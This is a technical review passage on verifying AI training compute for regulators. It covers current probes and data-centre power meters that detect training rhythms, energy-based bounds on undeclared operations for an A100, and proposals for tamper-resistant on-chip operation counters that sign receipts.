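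One alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand alarms an hour. The rate is also very uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour on decode. Kimpson calculates that a monitor could raise no alarms in so little decode time and still have a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour.

Unlike a flag in the earlier experiments, an alarm here means that the chip did something the operator had not declared, which need not be training. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor's alarm was on 99.8% of the time, and strangeness scores were about the same as for training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which doesn't establish a violation. Treating alarms this way is sensible, provided that honest operators can keep their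 declarations complete.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so the mistake was obvious. The mistake was much harder to notice when idling was missing from the recordings that defined permitted work but present in those that set the alarm threshold. Idling's high scores then raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes in the test, and it raised no alarm on permitted work either. Since a monitor that raises no alarms may be broken, the verifier can check it by having the chip do some known training. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the broken one flagged 0.17%.

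Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. A short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

Kimpson then applied Gargiulo and Kulp's method to the new recordings. The results should worry anyone who wants to install a ready-made classifier. The version trained on disguised examples flagged every window of honest prefill as training. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of three disguised runs. The two teams used different sampling rates, filters and model sizes, and Kimpson's copy of the method reached only 91% accuracy on the original data, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better. It does suggest that training a classifier to catch disguises can cause more false alarms on honest work that is poorly represented in its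 training data.

### The rhythm of a whole data centre

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a single meter on the main supply would be much simpler to install and guard than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether such a meter could detect the rhythm of a large training run. Measurements from real data centres are proprietary, so they simulated a data centre where either one large training run or inference accounted for 90% of the peak power, with smaller training jobs in the background. The simulated meter took 20 readings a second for five minutes.

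The rhythm of training steps, about one cycle a second, is harder to detect because its frequency varies. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and an overheated chip or a congested network can lengthen the steps for seconds to hours. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it varied by 0.4 cycles a second.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore use the Viterbi algorithm, which engineers developed further for tracking signals in sonar. They cut the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame j they calculate how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. L(j, k) is the logarithm of the strength at frequency number k, relative to the median for that frame. A path selects one frequency, k_j, in each frame, and the score of the best path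 is

V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(j, k_j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ].

The first sum is large when the path follows a strong rhythm. The second is a penalty for every jump between frequencies, so a path that jumps between random peaks scores low, while one that follows a slow drift is penalised only slightly. The alarm threshold, about 0.91, is the score that only 1% of simulated honest recordings exceed. An example of honest inference scored 0.73.

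At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, however much their rhythm drifted. This was within four percentage points of a benchmark that was given the exact statistics of both kinds of load.

A modest meter is enough if it is not too slow. Detection held up with two readings a second but fell to 33% with one. Each reading also has to be an average over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second, about one whole cycle, cancelled the highs and lows, and detection fell to 32%. Rahman and Tajdari's chip counters, read once a second, are also too slow to trace a one-second cycle, so the classifier has to rely on other evidence, such as how memory fills up and how power varies with memory use.

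A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would still mean about three false alarms a day. To avoid this, the researchers combine evidence from successive windows. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 honest ones and calculate p, roughly the fraction of honest windows that score at least as high. Each window then contributes a factor of 1/(2√p), and an alarm is raised when the product of all the factors so far exceeds 1,000. A window in the top 1% has a factor of 5, so five such windows in a row are enough (5^5 = 3,125). For an honest data centre the factor averages one, and the product rarely becomes large. Three false alarms occurred in 2,000 simulated honest days. The calculation assumes that honest windows are independent, which may not be true of a real data centre where some harmless machine runs in a regular cycle for weeks.

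Disguised training went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute windows but in at most 13% of day-long runs. The most effective disguise did not reduce throughput, but small-scale training that used it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements of the cycle's length, its phases and the drop in power. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference half themselves. It follows the way serving software is known to work, but they have not compared it with measured power. The detection rates depend on how irregular inference really is, so they are best read as a reason to run the experiment on a real data centre, which the researchers plan to do.

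### Access and confidentiality

The methods differ in who controls the reading and in what a flag means.

| Method | Who controls the reading | Meaning of a flag | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | Operator's software, unless secure hardware protects them | Training | 3.06% of windows |
| Timed puzzles | Verifier keeps the clock; operator's chip does the work | Chip busy or memory full | Not measured |
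| Current probe with classifier | Verifier | Training | No overall rate given |
| Current probe with declaration | Verifier | Undeclared work | 0.1% to 0.6% of windows |
| Data-centre power meter (simulated) | Verifier | A rhythm like that of training | Set at 1% of windows |

Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that controlling a probe on the chip's cables requires physical access to the server, protection against tampering, and probably inspectors who stay on site. A meter on the main supply needs much less access.

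A fast probe may also reveal too much. Other researchers have used such electrical and magnetic signals to reconstruct the design of neural networks, and even their parameters. Developers guard this information closely and could reasonably object to a regulator's probe. A slower probe might reveal less, and Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that it would still detect training, but none of these experiments measured how much a probe reveals at different speeds.

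### What remains untested

No one has yet tried any of these methods on a real cluster as large as those that train leading models. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips, and on these they detected at least 99.6% of disguised multi-chip training. The electrical-current probes have been tested on only one chip at a time. All the hardware came from Nvidia. The counter experiments included its Blackwell generation, but both current-probe experiments used the older H200, and it isn't known whether a classifier trained on the H200's current would work on another chip.

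Mixed workloads are another problem. Kimpson's declaration listed three activities of a single model with 168 million parameters. A cloud company serves many models, most of them far larger, under loads that change by the hour, and the reference would have to include every kind of permitted work. Kimpson and colleagues did not test how much more effort recording all of it would take. Some of the permitted work may itself be training, since most rules allow small runs. A meter on the main supply would pick up the rhythm of those runs too, and they say their tracker cannot identify which run a rhythm comes from or how large that run is.

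Some other workloads may look like training. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that do nothing but prefill, large batches of inference that run overnight, and non-AI programs that alternate between calculation and waiting. Large scientific simulations are a likely example, because their many chips also alternate between computing and exchanging results. A chip's own power management can produce a rhythm too. The researchers found one on a real A100 at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, inside the range that the tracker searches. They suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms for each data centre, as physicists do for gravitational-wave detectors. The non-AI workloads in the other experiments were mostly ordinary programs on one chip, so the false-alarm rate for the most confusing workloads is unknown.

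These methods also cannot recognise what a training run was for. Kimpson's monitor flagged a run that discarded every update as reliably as one that produced a model. Small runs are usually legal, so a verifier who has recognised training still needs to know how many operations it took. The electrical current probes used here cannot measure this, and an ordinary power meter can only set limits on it.

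## How tightly a power meter limits hidden computation

Every operation a chip executes takes energy, so a data centre's energy consumption limits how many operations its chips could have executed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposed that a verifier count operations by measuring the chips' power draw over time and multiplying the energy used by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy. It warned that this ratio is not straightforward to determine. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work could go unnoticed on an A100 because of this difficulty. They found that a power meter sets only a weak limit by itself, but that the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier also knows certain things about the chip and the work.

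### From power to operations

Their model treats the power draw at any moment as

P = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy that each operation takes. P₀ is the overhead, the power that goes into everything else, such as cooling and the current that leaks through transistors even when they are idle. The model counts hardware FLOP, and operations on whole numbers as well, so the verifier needs a declaration made on the same basis. A convenient unit for r is the picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. A chip that performs a trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each spends 1 watt on them.

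Suppose a perfect meter shows that a chip is drawing 300 watts, and the verifier knows that 80 of them are overhead. The other 220 watts are enough for 220 trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each, or 110 trillion at 2 pJ. So even with a perfect meter, a verifier who knows the energy per operation, r, only to within a factor of two knows the compute only to within a factor of two.

With honest workloads, a verifier can get a reasonable value of r by calibration. *FLOP Around and Find Out* ran 88 small training workloads on two of Nvidia's older V100 chips, repeatedly fitted an estimator to two-thirds of the workloads, and tested it on the rest. The median error was 12.9% with power readings alone. Adding data on memory activity and on traffic between the chips raised it to 15.1%, while a small neural network that used all the signals lowered it to 10.4%. Calibration was easier because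 all the workloads used 16-bit numbers and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time.

These errors are a poor guide to how accurate the estimates would be if an operator tried to mislead the verifier. When the author tried to mislead it, the median error rose to about 25% in the most successful case, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. Someone else might have found a more effective disguise. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the worst about every quantity the verifier cannot see, so their limit holds even if nobody has thought of the best disguise.

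### Why the energy per operation varies

A chip uses energy when its transistors switch between 0 and 1. In the standard model, the power that goes into switching is

α × C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. A chip that completes N operations per cycle performs F = N × f operations per second. Dividing the switching power by F gives

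r = α × (C / N) × V².

The frequency cancels out because a faster clock raises power and the number of operations in the same proportion. The other terms depend on the number format, the data, memory use and the voltage.

The number format has the largest effect, because multiplying longer numbers takes more circuitry. In Mark Horowitz's 2014 table of energy use, which Vivienne Sze of MIT uses in a presentation, multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2 pJ and multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 pJ. Today's chips need less energy for both, but the difference between formats remains.

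Data values affect power draw because a circuit that receives similar numbers one after another flips fewer bits. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests this is why multiplying matrices of random numbers takes more power. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse multiplied matrices of the same size but different contents on an A100. The power draw changed by up to 38%, although the multiplications took the same time to within microseconds. They repeated some of the tests on a V100 and an H100 and found the same trends.

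Moving data also takes energy. Reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 pJ in Horowitz's table, compared with 5 pJ from a small memory on the chip. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared matrix multiplications that differed in how often the chip could reuse data from its cache, a fast memory close to the processor. The chip drew 197 watts in one case and 236 watts in the other.

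The last factor is voltage, which users can't set directly, but the hardware lowers it when they lower the clock (*Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS*, 2026). Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the voltage can move by about 10% in either direction, which would change the energy per operation by a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. The slowest clock doesn't use the least energy, because the job takes longer and the overhead adds up. *GreenLLM* (2025) found that prefill used the least energy at about 1 GHz, on chips with a maximum clock of 1.41 GHz.

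Kimpson and colleagues measured three of these four effects on an A100. They multiplied matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, which takes 2 × 2,048³ or about 17 billion operations, and divided the energy used by that number. They tried 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two patterns of memory use. The format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the data by 1.88 and the memory pattern by only 1.04. Memory mattered little because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times once the chip has fetched it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in work that depends more on memory.

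Across all the combinations, an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (pJ), a 25-fold range. A verifier who had to allow for that whole range would learn very little from a power meter. The main result therefore assumes that the verifier has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in its declared format. For 16-bit floating-point work, the range then narrows to 1.10–2.19 pJ.

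### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Over a whole observation period, the total energy is

E = r_d × D + r_u × U + E₀,

where D is the number of declared operations, U is the number of undeclared ones, r_d and r_u are their average energy costs, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier gets E from the meter and D from the declaration. The calculation assumes that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm.

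Undeclared work can only add to the energy, so the verifier has grounds for an alarm only if E is higher than honest work could explain. Let r_high and r_low be the highest and lowest possible costs of a declared operation, and E_high and E_low the highest and lowest possible overheads. An honest operator might use as much as r_high × D + E_high. But the declared work and the overhead might in fact have taken only r_low × D + E_low, and the difference could have gone into undeclared operations. If each of those took the least energy possible, r_min, then

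U = [(r_high − r_low) × D + (E_high − E_low)] / r_min.

It is easier to compare chips if U is a fraction of the machine's capacity, M, the number of operations that the chip could perform in the period at its peak rate in the declared format. D/M is the declared utilisation, h. Dividing by M gives the energy limit:

U/M = s × h + b,

where s = (r_high − r_low) / r_min and b = (E_high − E_low) / (r_min × M). (The s here is unrelated to the standard deviation of a meter's error.) The first term grows with the amount of declared work, because every declared operation has an uncertain cost. The second comes from the uncertainty about overhead and exists even if the operator declares nothing.

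Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the undeclared work uses a number format that runs g times as fast as the declared one, the capacity limit is

U/M = (1 − h) × g.

An A100 can do at most 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, twice its 16-bit peak of 312 trillion, so g is 2 when the declared work is 16-bit and the undeclared work might be 8-bit.

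Undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound is the smaller of the two. A chip with little declared work has plenty of spare time, but its declaration gives little room for unexplained energy. A chip with a lot of declared work has the opposite combination. The energy limit rises with h and the capacity limit falls, so the worst case lies where they are equal:

s × h + b = (1 − h) × g, which gives h = (g − b) / (s + g).

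Putting this value of h into either limit gives

worst-case bound = g × (s + b) / (s + g).

This holds as long as b is smaller than g. If b is larger, the overhead alone could account for the energy of a chip running undeclared work all the time, and the bound is g.

The length of the observation period doesn't appear in the result, because the unexplained energy and the capacity both grow in proportion to it. The bound is the same fraction of capacity over a year as over a day, but 365 times as many operations could go unnoticed over the year.

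### The result for an A100

The formula needs two more measurements. For the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues recorded the A100's power in five idle states, from a cold chip with no program loaded to one that had just finished heavy work. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. After adding a 5% tolerance for the meter at each end, they put the uncertainty in the overhead at 41.2 watts. *Energy Calculus* (2026) gives only 40 to 60 watts for an idle A100, another sign that a verifier can't treat overhead as a known constant.

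For r_min, they needed the energy that an extra operation adds to a chip that is already switched on. They ran a fixed amount of 16-bit work in a 10-second window, added increasing amounts of 8-bit work, and measured how fast the energy rose. Each extra operation took 0.53 pJ, and they used the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.51 pJ. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given about 0.79 pJ, because that figure includes idle power the chip would have drawn anyway. Since s and b are both divided by r_min, using the higher figure would have made the bound look tighter than it is.

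The numbers are then

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14,

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) = 0.26,

worst-case bound = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16.

The worst case occurs at a declared utilisation of 42%. The chip then performs an average of 131 trillion declared operations per second, and the uncertainty of 1.09 pJ in the energy each one uses amounts to 143 watts. Adding the 41 watts of overhead uncertainty leaves 184 watts that the verifier cannot account for. At 0.51 pJ each, that is enough power for about 361 trillion undeclared operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. The bound can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast, so the 58% of the period that the declared work leaves free is enough for 116% of the 16-bit capacity.

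The bound is lower at other utilisations, falling to 0.47 if the declared utilisation is 10% and 0.20 if it is 90%. But large training runs usually achieve about 30% to 50%, where the bound is between 0.90 and 1.16. For example, 10,600 A100s at 50% utilisation would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in ten weeks. Even if each chip had its own meter, the verifier could not rule out another 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the amount declared.

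The true worst case may be lower than 1.16. The calculation sets declared work, overhead and undeclared work to their extremes at once, and Kimpson and colleagues do not show that any real workload could combine them. It also uses Nvidia's published peak speeds, and with the speeds they measured, the bound falls to 0.91. But they showed experimentally that at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity can go unnoticed, so under their assumptions the true worst case for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is far too large for a verifier who needs to exclude a hidden training run. For the cluster of 10,600 chips, it is about 8 × 10^24 operations, most of another run at the European threshold.

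### What further checks add

The formula also shows that a verifier could tighten the limit by narrowing the range of energy that declared work might use, raising the minimum energy that undeclared work needs, or narrowing the overhead. Kimpson and colleagues go through a series of such steps, shown in the table. Each step keeps the conditions of those above it.

| Step | Condition | Worst-case bound |
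|---|---|---|
| Check the declared number format | The declared work really ran, in that format | 1.16 |
| Observe the clock and memory use | A trustworthy way to do so, which doesn't exist yet | Not calculated |
| Re-execute the declared work | Its energy cost on the verifier's chips matches that on the operator's to within 0.05 pJ per operation | 0.34 |
| Limit undeclared work to measured transformer blocks | The undeclared work takes at least as much energy per operation as those blocks | 0.071 |
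| Narrow the overhead | The chip has a program and data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Re-executing the declared work on trusted hardware shows how much energy it takes with the data the operator used. The verifier then needs to allow only for differences between the trusted hardware and the operator's, instead of the full range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. With an allowance of 0.05 pJ, s falls from 2.14 to 0.10 and the bound falls to 0.34. Most of the remaining bound comes from the overhead, since the bound would still be 0.26 if the hardware matched perfectly and s were zero.

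The allowance of 0.05 pJ is an assumption. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same version, the results agreed to within 2% to 3%. Gregersen and colleagues saw similar variation, and their readings occasionally shifted by up to 10 watts when they switched machines. Chips of another model, or with different firmware or cooling, could differ more. If the allowance were 0.2 pJ, the bound would be 0.54. It would therefore help a verifier to keep some chips of the same model as the operator's, which may be difficult if the operator designs its own.

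Re-execution achieves this gain only if the verifier also knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the work. Clock speed determines voltage, which may change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. A verifier who measures 2.19 pJ per operation at one clock speed can't rule out that the same work took 1.46 pJ at another speed in the operator's data centre. The uncertainty is then 0.73 pJ instead of 0.05 pJ, and the formula gives a bound of about 1, hardly better than the 1.16 without re-execution.

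Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to determine a chip's clock frequency. The chip could report it in a form that the verifier can authenticate, the data centre could lock its clocks by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the radio signals that the circuit emits at its switching frequency. Verifiers can't use any of these methods today. An authenticated reading from the chip looks like a modest addition to hardware that would sign other measurements anyway, whereas locking the clock would also restrict honest operators who lower it to save energy.

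The largest proportional improvement, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the operator would want to hide only useful computation. The minimum of 0.51 pJ per operation was for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. To find a more realistic minimum, the researchers took one layer, called a transformer block, from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They converted most of its arithmetic to 8-bit numbers and ran real text through it. Each operation took at least 2.53 pJ in one version of the test and 3.16 pJ in the other. At 2.53 pJ instead of 0.51, the same unexplained energy would be enough for only a fifth as many operations.

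This step deserves less confidence than re-execution. Kimpson and colleagues tested only two configurations of one layer, and they say that other useful computations might take less energy. An operator could choose work that doesn't resemble the test. Before relying on the lower figure, a verifier would have to measure many more kinds of work, including training itself, and would still have to argue that no useful work falls below it.

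They also consider a milder assumption, that the undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers, which they think is almost certainly true of a large training run on A100s. This reduces the bound from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier also re-executes the declared work and knows the clock. The assumption is easier to defend for the A100 than for newer chips such as the H100, which can also train with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

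The last step excludes the cold idle state from the overhead. A chip that is working throughout the period has a program and data in memory, and the lowest reading in that state was 73.4 watts rather than 62.9. This reduces the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and the bound from 0.071 to 0.059. Taken first, the same step would lower the bound only from 1.16 to 1.12, because most of the uncertainty at that point comes from the power drawn by the declared work. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly with a trusted sensor, only the meter's tolerance of about 8.5 watts would remain, and the bound would fall to 0.030.

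For the cluster of 10,600 chips at 50% utilisation, all the steps together would reduce the undeclared compute that the verifier can't exclude from 2 × 10^25 operations to about 10^24. The verifier could then rule out a second run at the European threshold of 10^25, but not a run at the lower threshold of 10^23. However, a verifier who doubts the assumption about transformer blocks can't get the bound below 0.34, and one who can't observe the clock can't get it below about 1.

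### Gaps in the measurements

All the experiments used one chip model, Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020. The formula should apply to other chips, but the results depend on how much energy each number format uses and how fast it runs, and both have changed in later generations.

A more serious gap is that the clock speed hardly varied. The computing platform didn't let the researchers set it, and the chip's control software kept it within 3% while they measured the energy used by declared work. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ therefore leaves out most of the effect of voltage, although the operator in their model is free to choose the clock speed, so 1.16 may be too low as a worst case. As a rough illustration, if a lower voltage reduced both the 1.10 and the 0.51 by a factor of 1.5 and changed nothing else, the bound would be about 1.5. It could never exceed 2, however uncertain the energy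 figures were, because the capacity limit doesn't depend on them.

Kimpson and colleagues also measured energy with a counter on the chip, whereas a verifier would use a separate meter on the power supply. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so they used the 5% that Nvidia gives for power readings on much older chips. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the power readings on A100s and H100s cover only 25% of the running time, so a chip could draw quite different power the rest of the time without affecting the reading. Nobody has documented whether the energy counter has the same fault. A separate meter would avoid it, but would also measure power-conversion losses and cooling energy, which would add to the uncertainty about overhead.

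The bound uses only the total energy over the period, not how the power rises and falls. Real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily fast, and an operator might have to declare when each job ran. A verifier who used these constraints could probably exclude some of the workloads that the bound allows, but no one has calculated how many.

There is also no bound yet on the computation that could be hidden in a whole data centre. Many chips share its power supply and cooling, and each has its own utilisation and overhead. The total that a shared meter could miss depends on how the operator divides the declared work among them. Kimpson and colleagues leave this calculation as an open question, so a regulator can't yet use the A100 figures to work out how much a single meter at the main supply would miss.

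## Chips that count and sign their own operations

A power meter can only put an upper bound on how many operations a chip executed, but the chip itself can count them. AI chips already contain performance counters, which programmers use to diagnose slow software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that these counters register floating-point operations, memory accesses and data moving between chips, but that users can reset them. Like other telemetry, the readings also reach the verifier through the operator's software. Several groups have therefore proposed building a meter into the chip that signs its readings and cannot be reset by the operator.

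*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), an older proposal, recommended that an AI laboratory measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail and report whether others could adopt the method. This could show how precisely a cooperative developer can measure its compute, but a verifier would still have to trust the developer's result.

### From a counter to a signed count

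A secure meter needs a counter that can only go up and keeps its value when the chip loses power. Flash memory keeps data without power, but it is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor that stores enough charge to save it once more if the power fails.

To sign the count, the chip generates two linked numbers called keys. The private key stays on the chip, and the verifier receives the public key before measurements begin. The chip computes a signature from the count and the private key, and the verifier uses the public key to check that the signature matches the count. The check fails if even one digit of the count has changed, so the operator can deliver the reading but cannot alter it without detection. The signature shows which chip the count came from, but not whether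 the count is accurate.

Clock cycles are the simplest thing to count. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument that they are easy to track, relatively hard to tamper with and a good proxy for operations. But an A100 can perform at most about 221,000 16-bit operations per cycle (312 trillion per second divided by a maximum clock of 1.41 GHz), and the cycle count is the same whether it achieves 30% or 50% of that. A cycle counter is therefore a more trustworthy record of chip-hours, and the verifier would still have to estimate utilisation unless the chip counted the operations themselves. The cycle count would also help a verifier with a power meter, because cycles divided by elapsed time give the average clock speed, which the energy calculation needs.

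### The guarantee processor

A count for one chip doesn't show which model the operations went into. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, a design that the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned researchers to explore, is meant to solve this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions to an AI chip. One is a "guarantee processor", a small separate processor that observes what the AI chip does and signs statements about it. The other is an enclosure around the chip and this processor that erases the private key if it detects tampering, so the device can no longer sign anything.

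Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose placing a component called an interlock on the path that data take into and out of the chip. For this they favour the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. The interlock can tag each piece of outgoing data with a record of the computation that produced it. Petrie and colleagues call this record a receipt.

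### A receipt passing between two chips

Suppose chips A and B train a model together. Each has a copy of the model and processes half of the training data. Each chip uses its half to calculate a gradient, a list of adjustments that would reduce the model's error. The chips then exchange gradients, average them and make the same adjustments to both copies.

In Petrie and Aarne's method, "multi-accelerator FLOP counting", the operator first switches chips A and B off and on again to clear their memory. Each chip's interlock then generates a new identifier and starts a log at zero. If A executes 5 trillion operations to calculate its gradient and B executes 4 trillion, the chips send each other their gradients with the logs "A: 5" and "B: 4". Each interlock adds the other's entry to its own log, so both logs contain A: 5 and B: 4, for a correct total of 9 trillion.

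Even this single exchange could lead to double counting. Each chip now has a copy of the model with a receipt for 9 trillion operations. If the receipts gave only totals, a verifier who added them up would get 18 trillion. Because the receipts list operations by origin, the verifier can see that both cover the same work and count it once.

The mistake grows as training continues. The table shows the effect of both chips repeating the step, and compares the logs with a simpler scheme. In that scheme, each chip keeps one running total and adds to it any total that arrives with incoming data. All figures are in trillions of operations.

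| Moment | A's log | B's log | True total | Running totals (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradients calculated | A: 5 | B: 4 | 9 | 5, 4 |
| First exchange | A: 5, B: 4 | A: 5, B: 4 | 9 | 9, 9 |
| Second gradients calculated | A: 10, B: 4 | A: 5, B: 8 | 18 | 14, 13 |
| Second exchange | A: 10, B: 8 | A: 10, B: 8 | 18 | 27, 27 |

When an incoming log has an entry for a source that is already listed, the interlock keeps the higher number instead of adding the two. Each source's count is cumulative, so the higher number includes the lower one. The running totals, however, count old work again at every exchange. After ten exchanges they would be 9,207 trillion, when the true figure was 90 trillion.

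Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The log would be larger relative to short messages, but they suggest that some chips could summarise the counts of a whole group.

The guarantee processors can add up all the recorded operations behind a finished model by following the receipts back to the random numbers training started from. They can then sign a statement that the model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or how many chips took part.

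### What an exact count leaves open

None of these proposals gives a measured error for such a meter. A digital counter should have almost no random error, and the other bookkeeping errors look small. Losing an hour of a 90-day run would make the count about 0.05% too low. Data streamed off the chip also need a small allowance, because the log goes out first and the chip may perform more operations before the stream ends. Petrie and Aarne point out that this allowance doesn't accumulate. An error well below 1% therefore seems possible for executed operations, compared with about 26% for an estimate from billing records.

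However, their method assumes that each interlock already has an accurate count for its own chip. They suggest getting this count from performance counters, the chip's code or its power draw. An estimate from power draw would have the same errors as a power meter, and ordinary performance counters are not secure. The rules for combining the counts are therefore much better developed than the ways of obtaining them. As a safeguard, they propose that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations and compare the results. This would show that the recorded calculations took place, but would not by itself show that the record was complete.

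Even a perfect count of operations would not always be the figure a rule requires. The use of different number formats is the easiest problem to fix, because a meter can keep a separate tally for each format, so the verifier no longer has to guess which one the chip used.

Repeated operations are harder to subtract. The meter counts hardware FLOP, so the verifier needs to know what each operation was for to identify the repeats. Petrie and Aarne recommend research on logging every operation together with the data it used, which might also provide this information. They estimate that such a log would grow by 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or a gigabyte a second for a cluster of 100,000, so the chips would have to analyse it in pieces. Developing a language for the log and a way to check it would take about 20 person-years.

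The receipts can overcount or undercount abandoned work. They include everything a contributing chip did between its restart and its last message, even a failed experiment that had nothing to do with the model. But they leave out work whose results the chips never sent on, such as unsuccessful attempts to generate synthetic training data. The European Commission's definition does roughly the opposite, excluding failed experiments and including discarded synthetic data.

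The rule must specify how to count compute for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If the older model also has receipts, the new model's total includes the older model's training compute. For example, if the new model took 10^24 operations to train and the older one took 10^26, the new model's receipt would show 1.01 × 10^26. A regulator might want that total or only the 10^24 operations used to train the new model.

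If the older model ran on chips without meters, the interlock can record only the amount of incoming data and a hash that identifies it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect samples of the data and attest that humans produced it. Alternatively, the system could delay the use of outside data. They calculate that with a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations through successive runs of 10^26 would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of data could enter without a delay, as long as the log tracked the total.

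Developers may also improve or combine models on chips outside the system. Petrie and colleagues think such work is unlikely to add more capability than a tenfold increase in compute would, and they recommend setting thresholds cautiously to allow for it. A possible tenfold difference is much larger than any likely error in the counter.

### How close such a meter is

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Ansari puts on-chip metering in the "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. This is one step above the lowest category, "speculative". Billing records and physical inspections are "currently deployable". The ratings rely on published work, so they may miss progress inside chip companies. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of their design, but it measures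 power.

Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. Adapting existing performance counters would cost least, but engineers designed them for debugging, and they offer the weakest protection. The second design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. This provides redundancy, but no single boundary protects all the blocks. The third design puts a guarantee processor in an enclosure, which is easier to protect, but the meter depends entirely on that one component, which might also slow down the chip's traffic.

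Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements. This division seems sensible because a company that tampers with its chips risks prosecution and exposure by whistleblowers, while a state has more resources and more control over the people who might report tampering.

The report by O'Gara and colleagues came out of a 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It gives no feasibility ratings and treats many basic choices as open research questions, including which quantities to count, how to protect the readings on their way to the component that signs them, and how to combine reports from many chips. It also warns that a meter has to withstand attacks by the chip's user, while most existing security hardware is built to protect that user from attackers.

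Building the meter into new chips would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stop being useful for the most advanced training. On that estimate, a manufacturer that started work in late 2026 would finish the transition between 2030 and 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

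### Tampering, older chips and remote control

Petrie and Aarne concede that states could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today, although nobody knows what this would cost per chip. They argue that a verifier mainly needs to notice large-scale tampering, and that seals, cameras and random inspections can make detection likely. For example, if an operator had tampered with 1,000 of 100,000 chips, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. The argument is most persuasive when a violation requires many altered chips and inspectors can recognise them.

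Enclosures also make repairs difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips in each enclosure, so that technicians don't have to open it after every failure.

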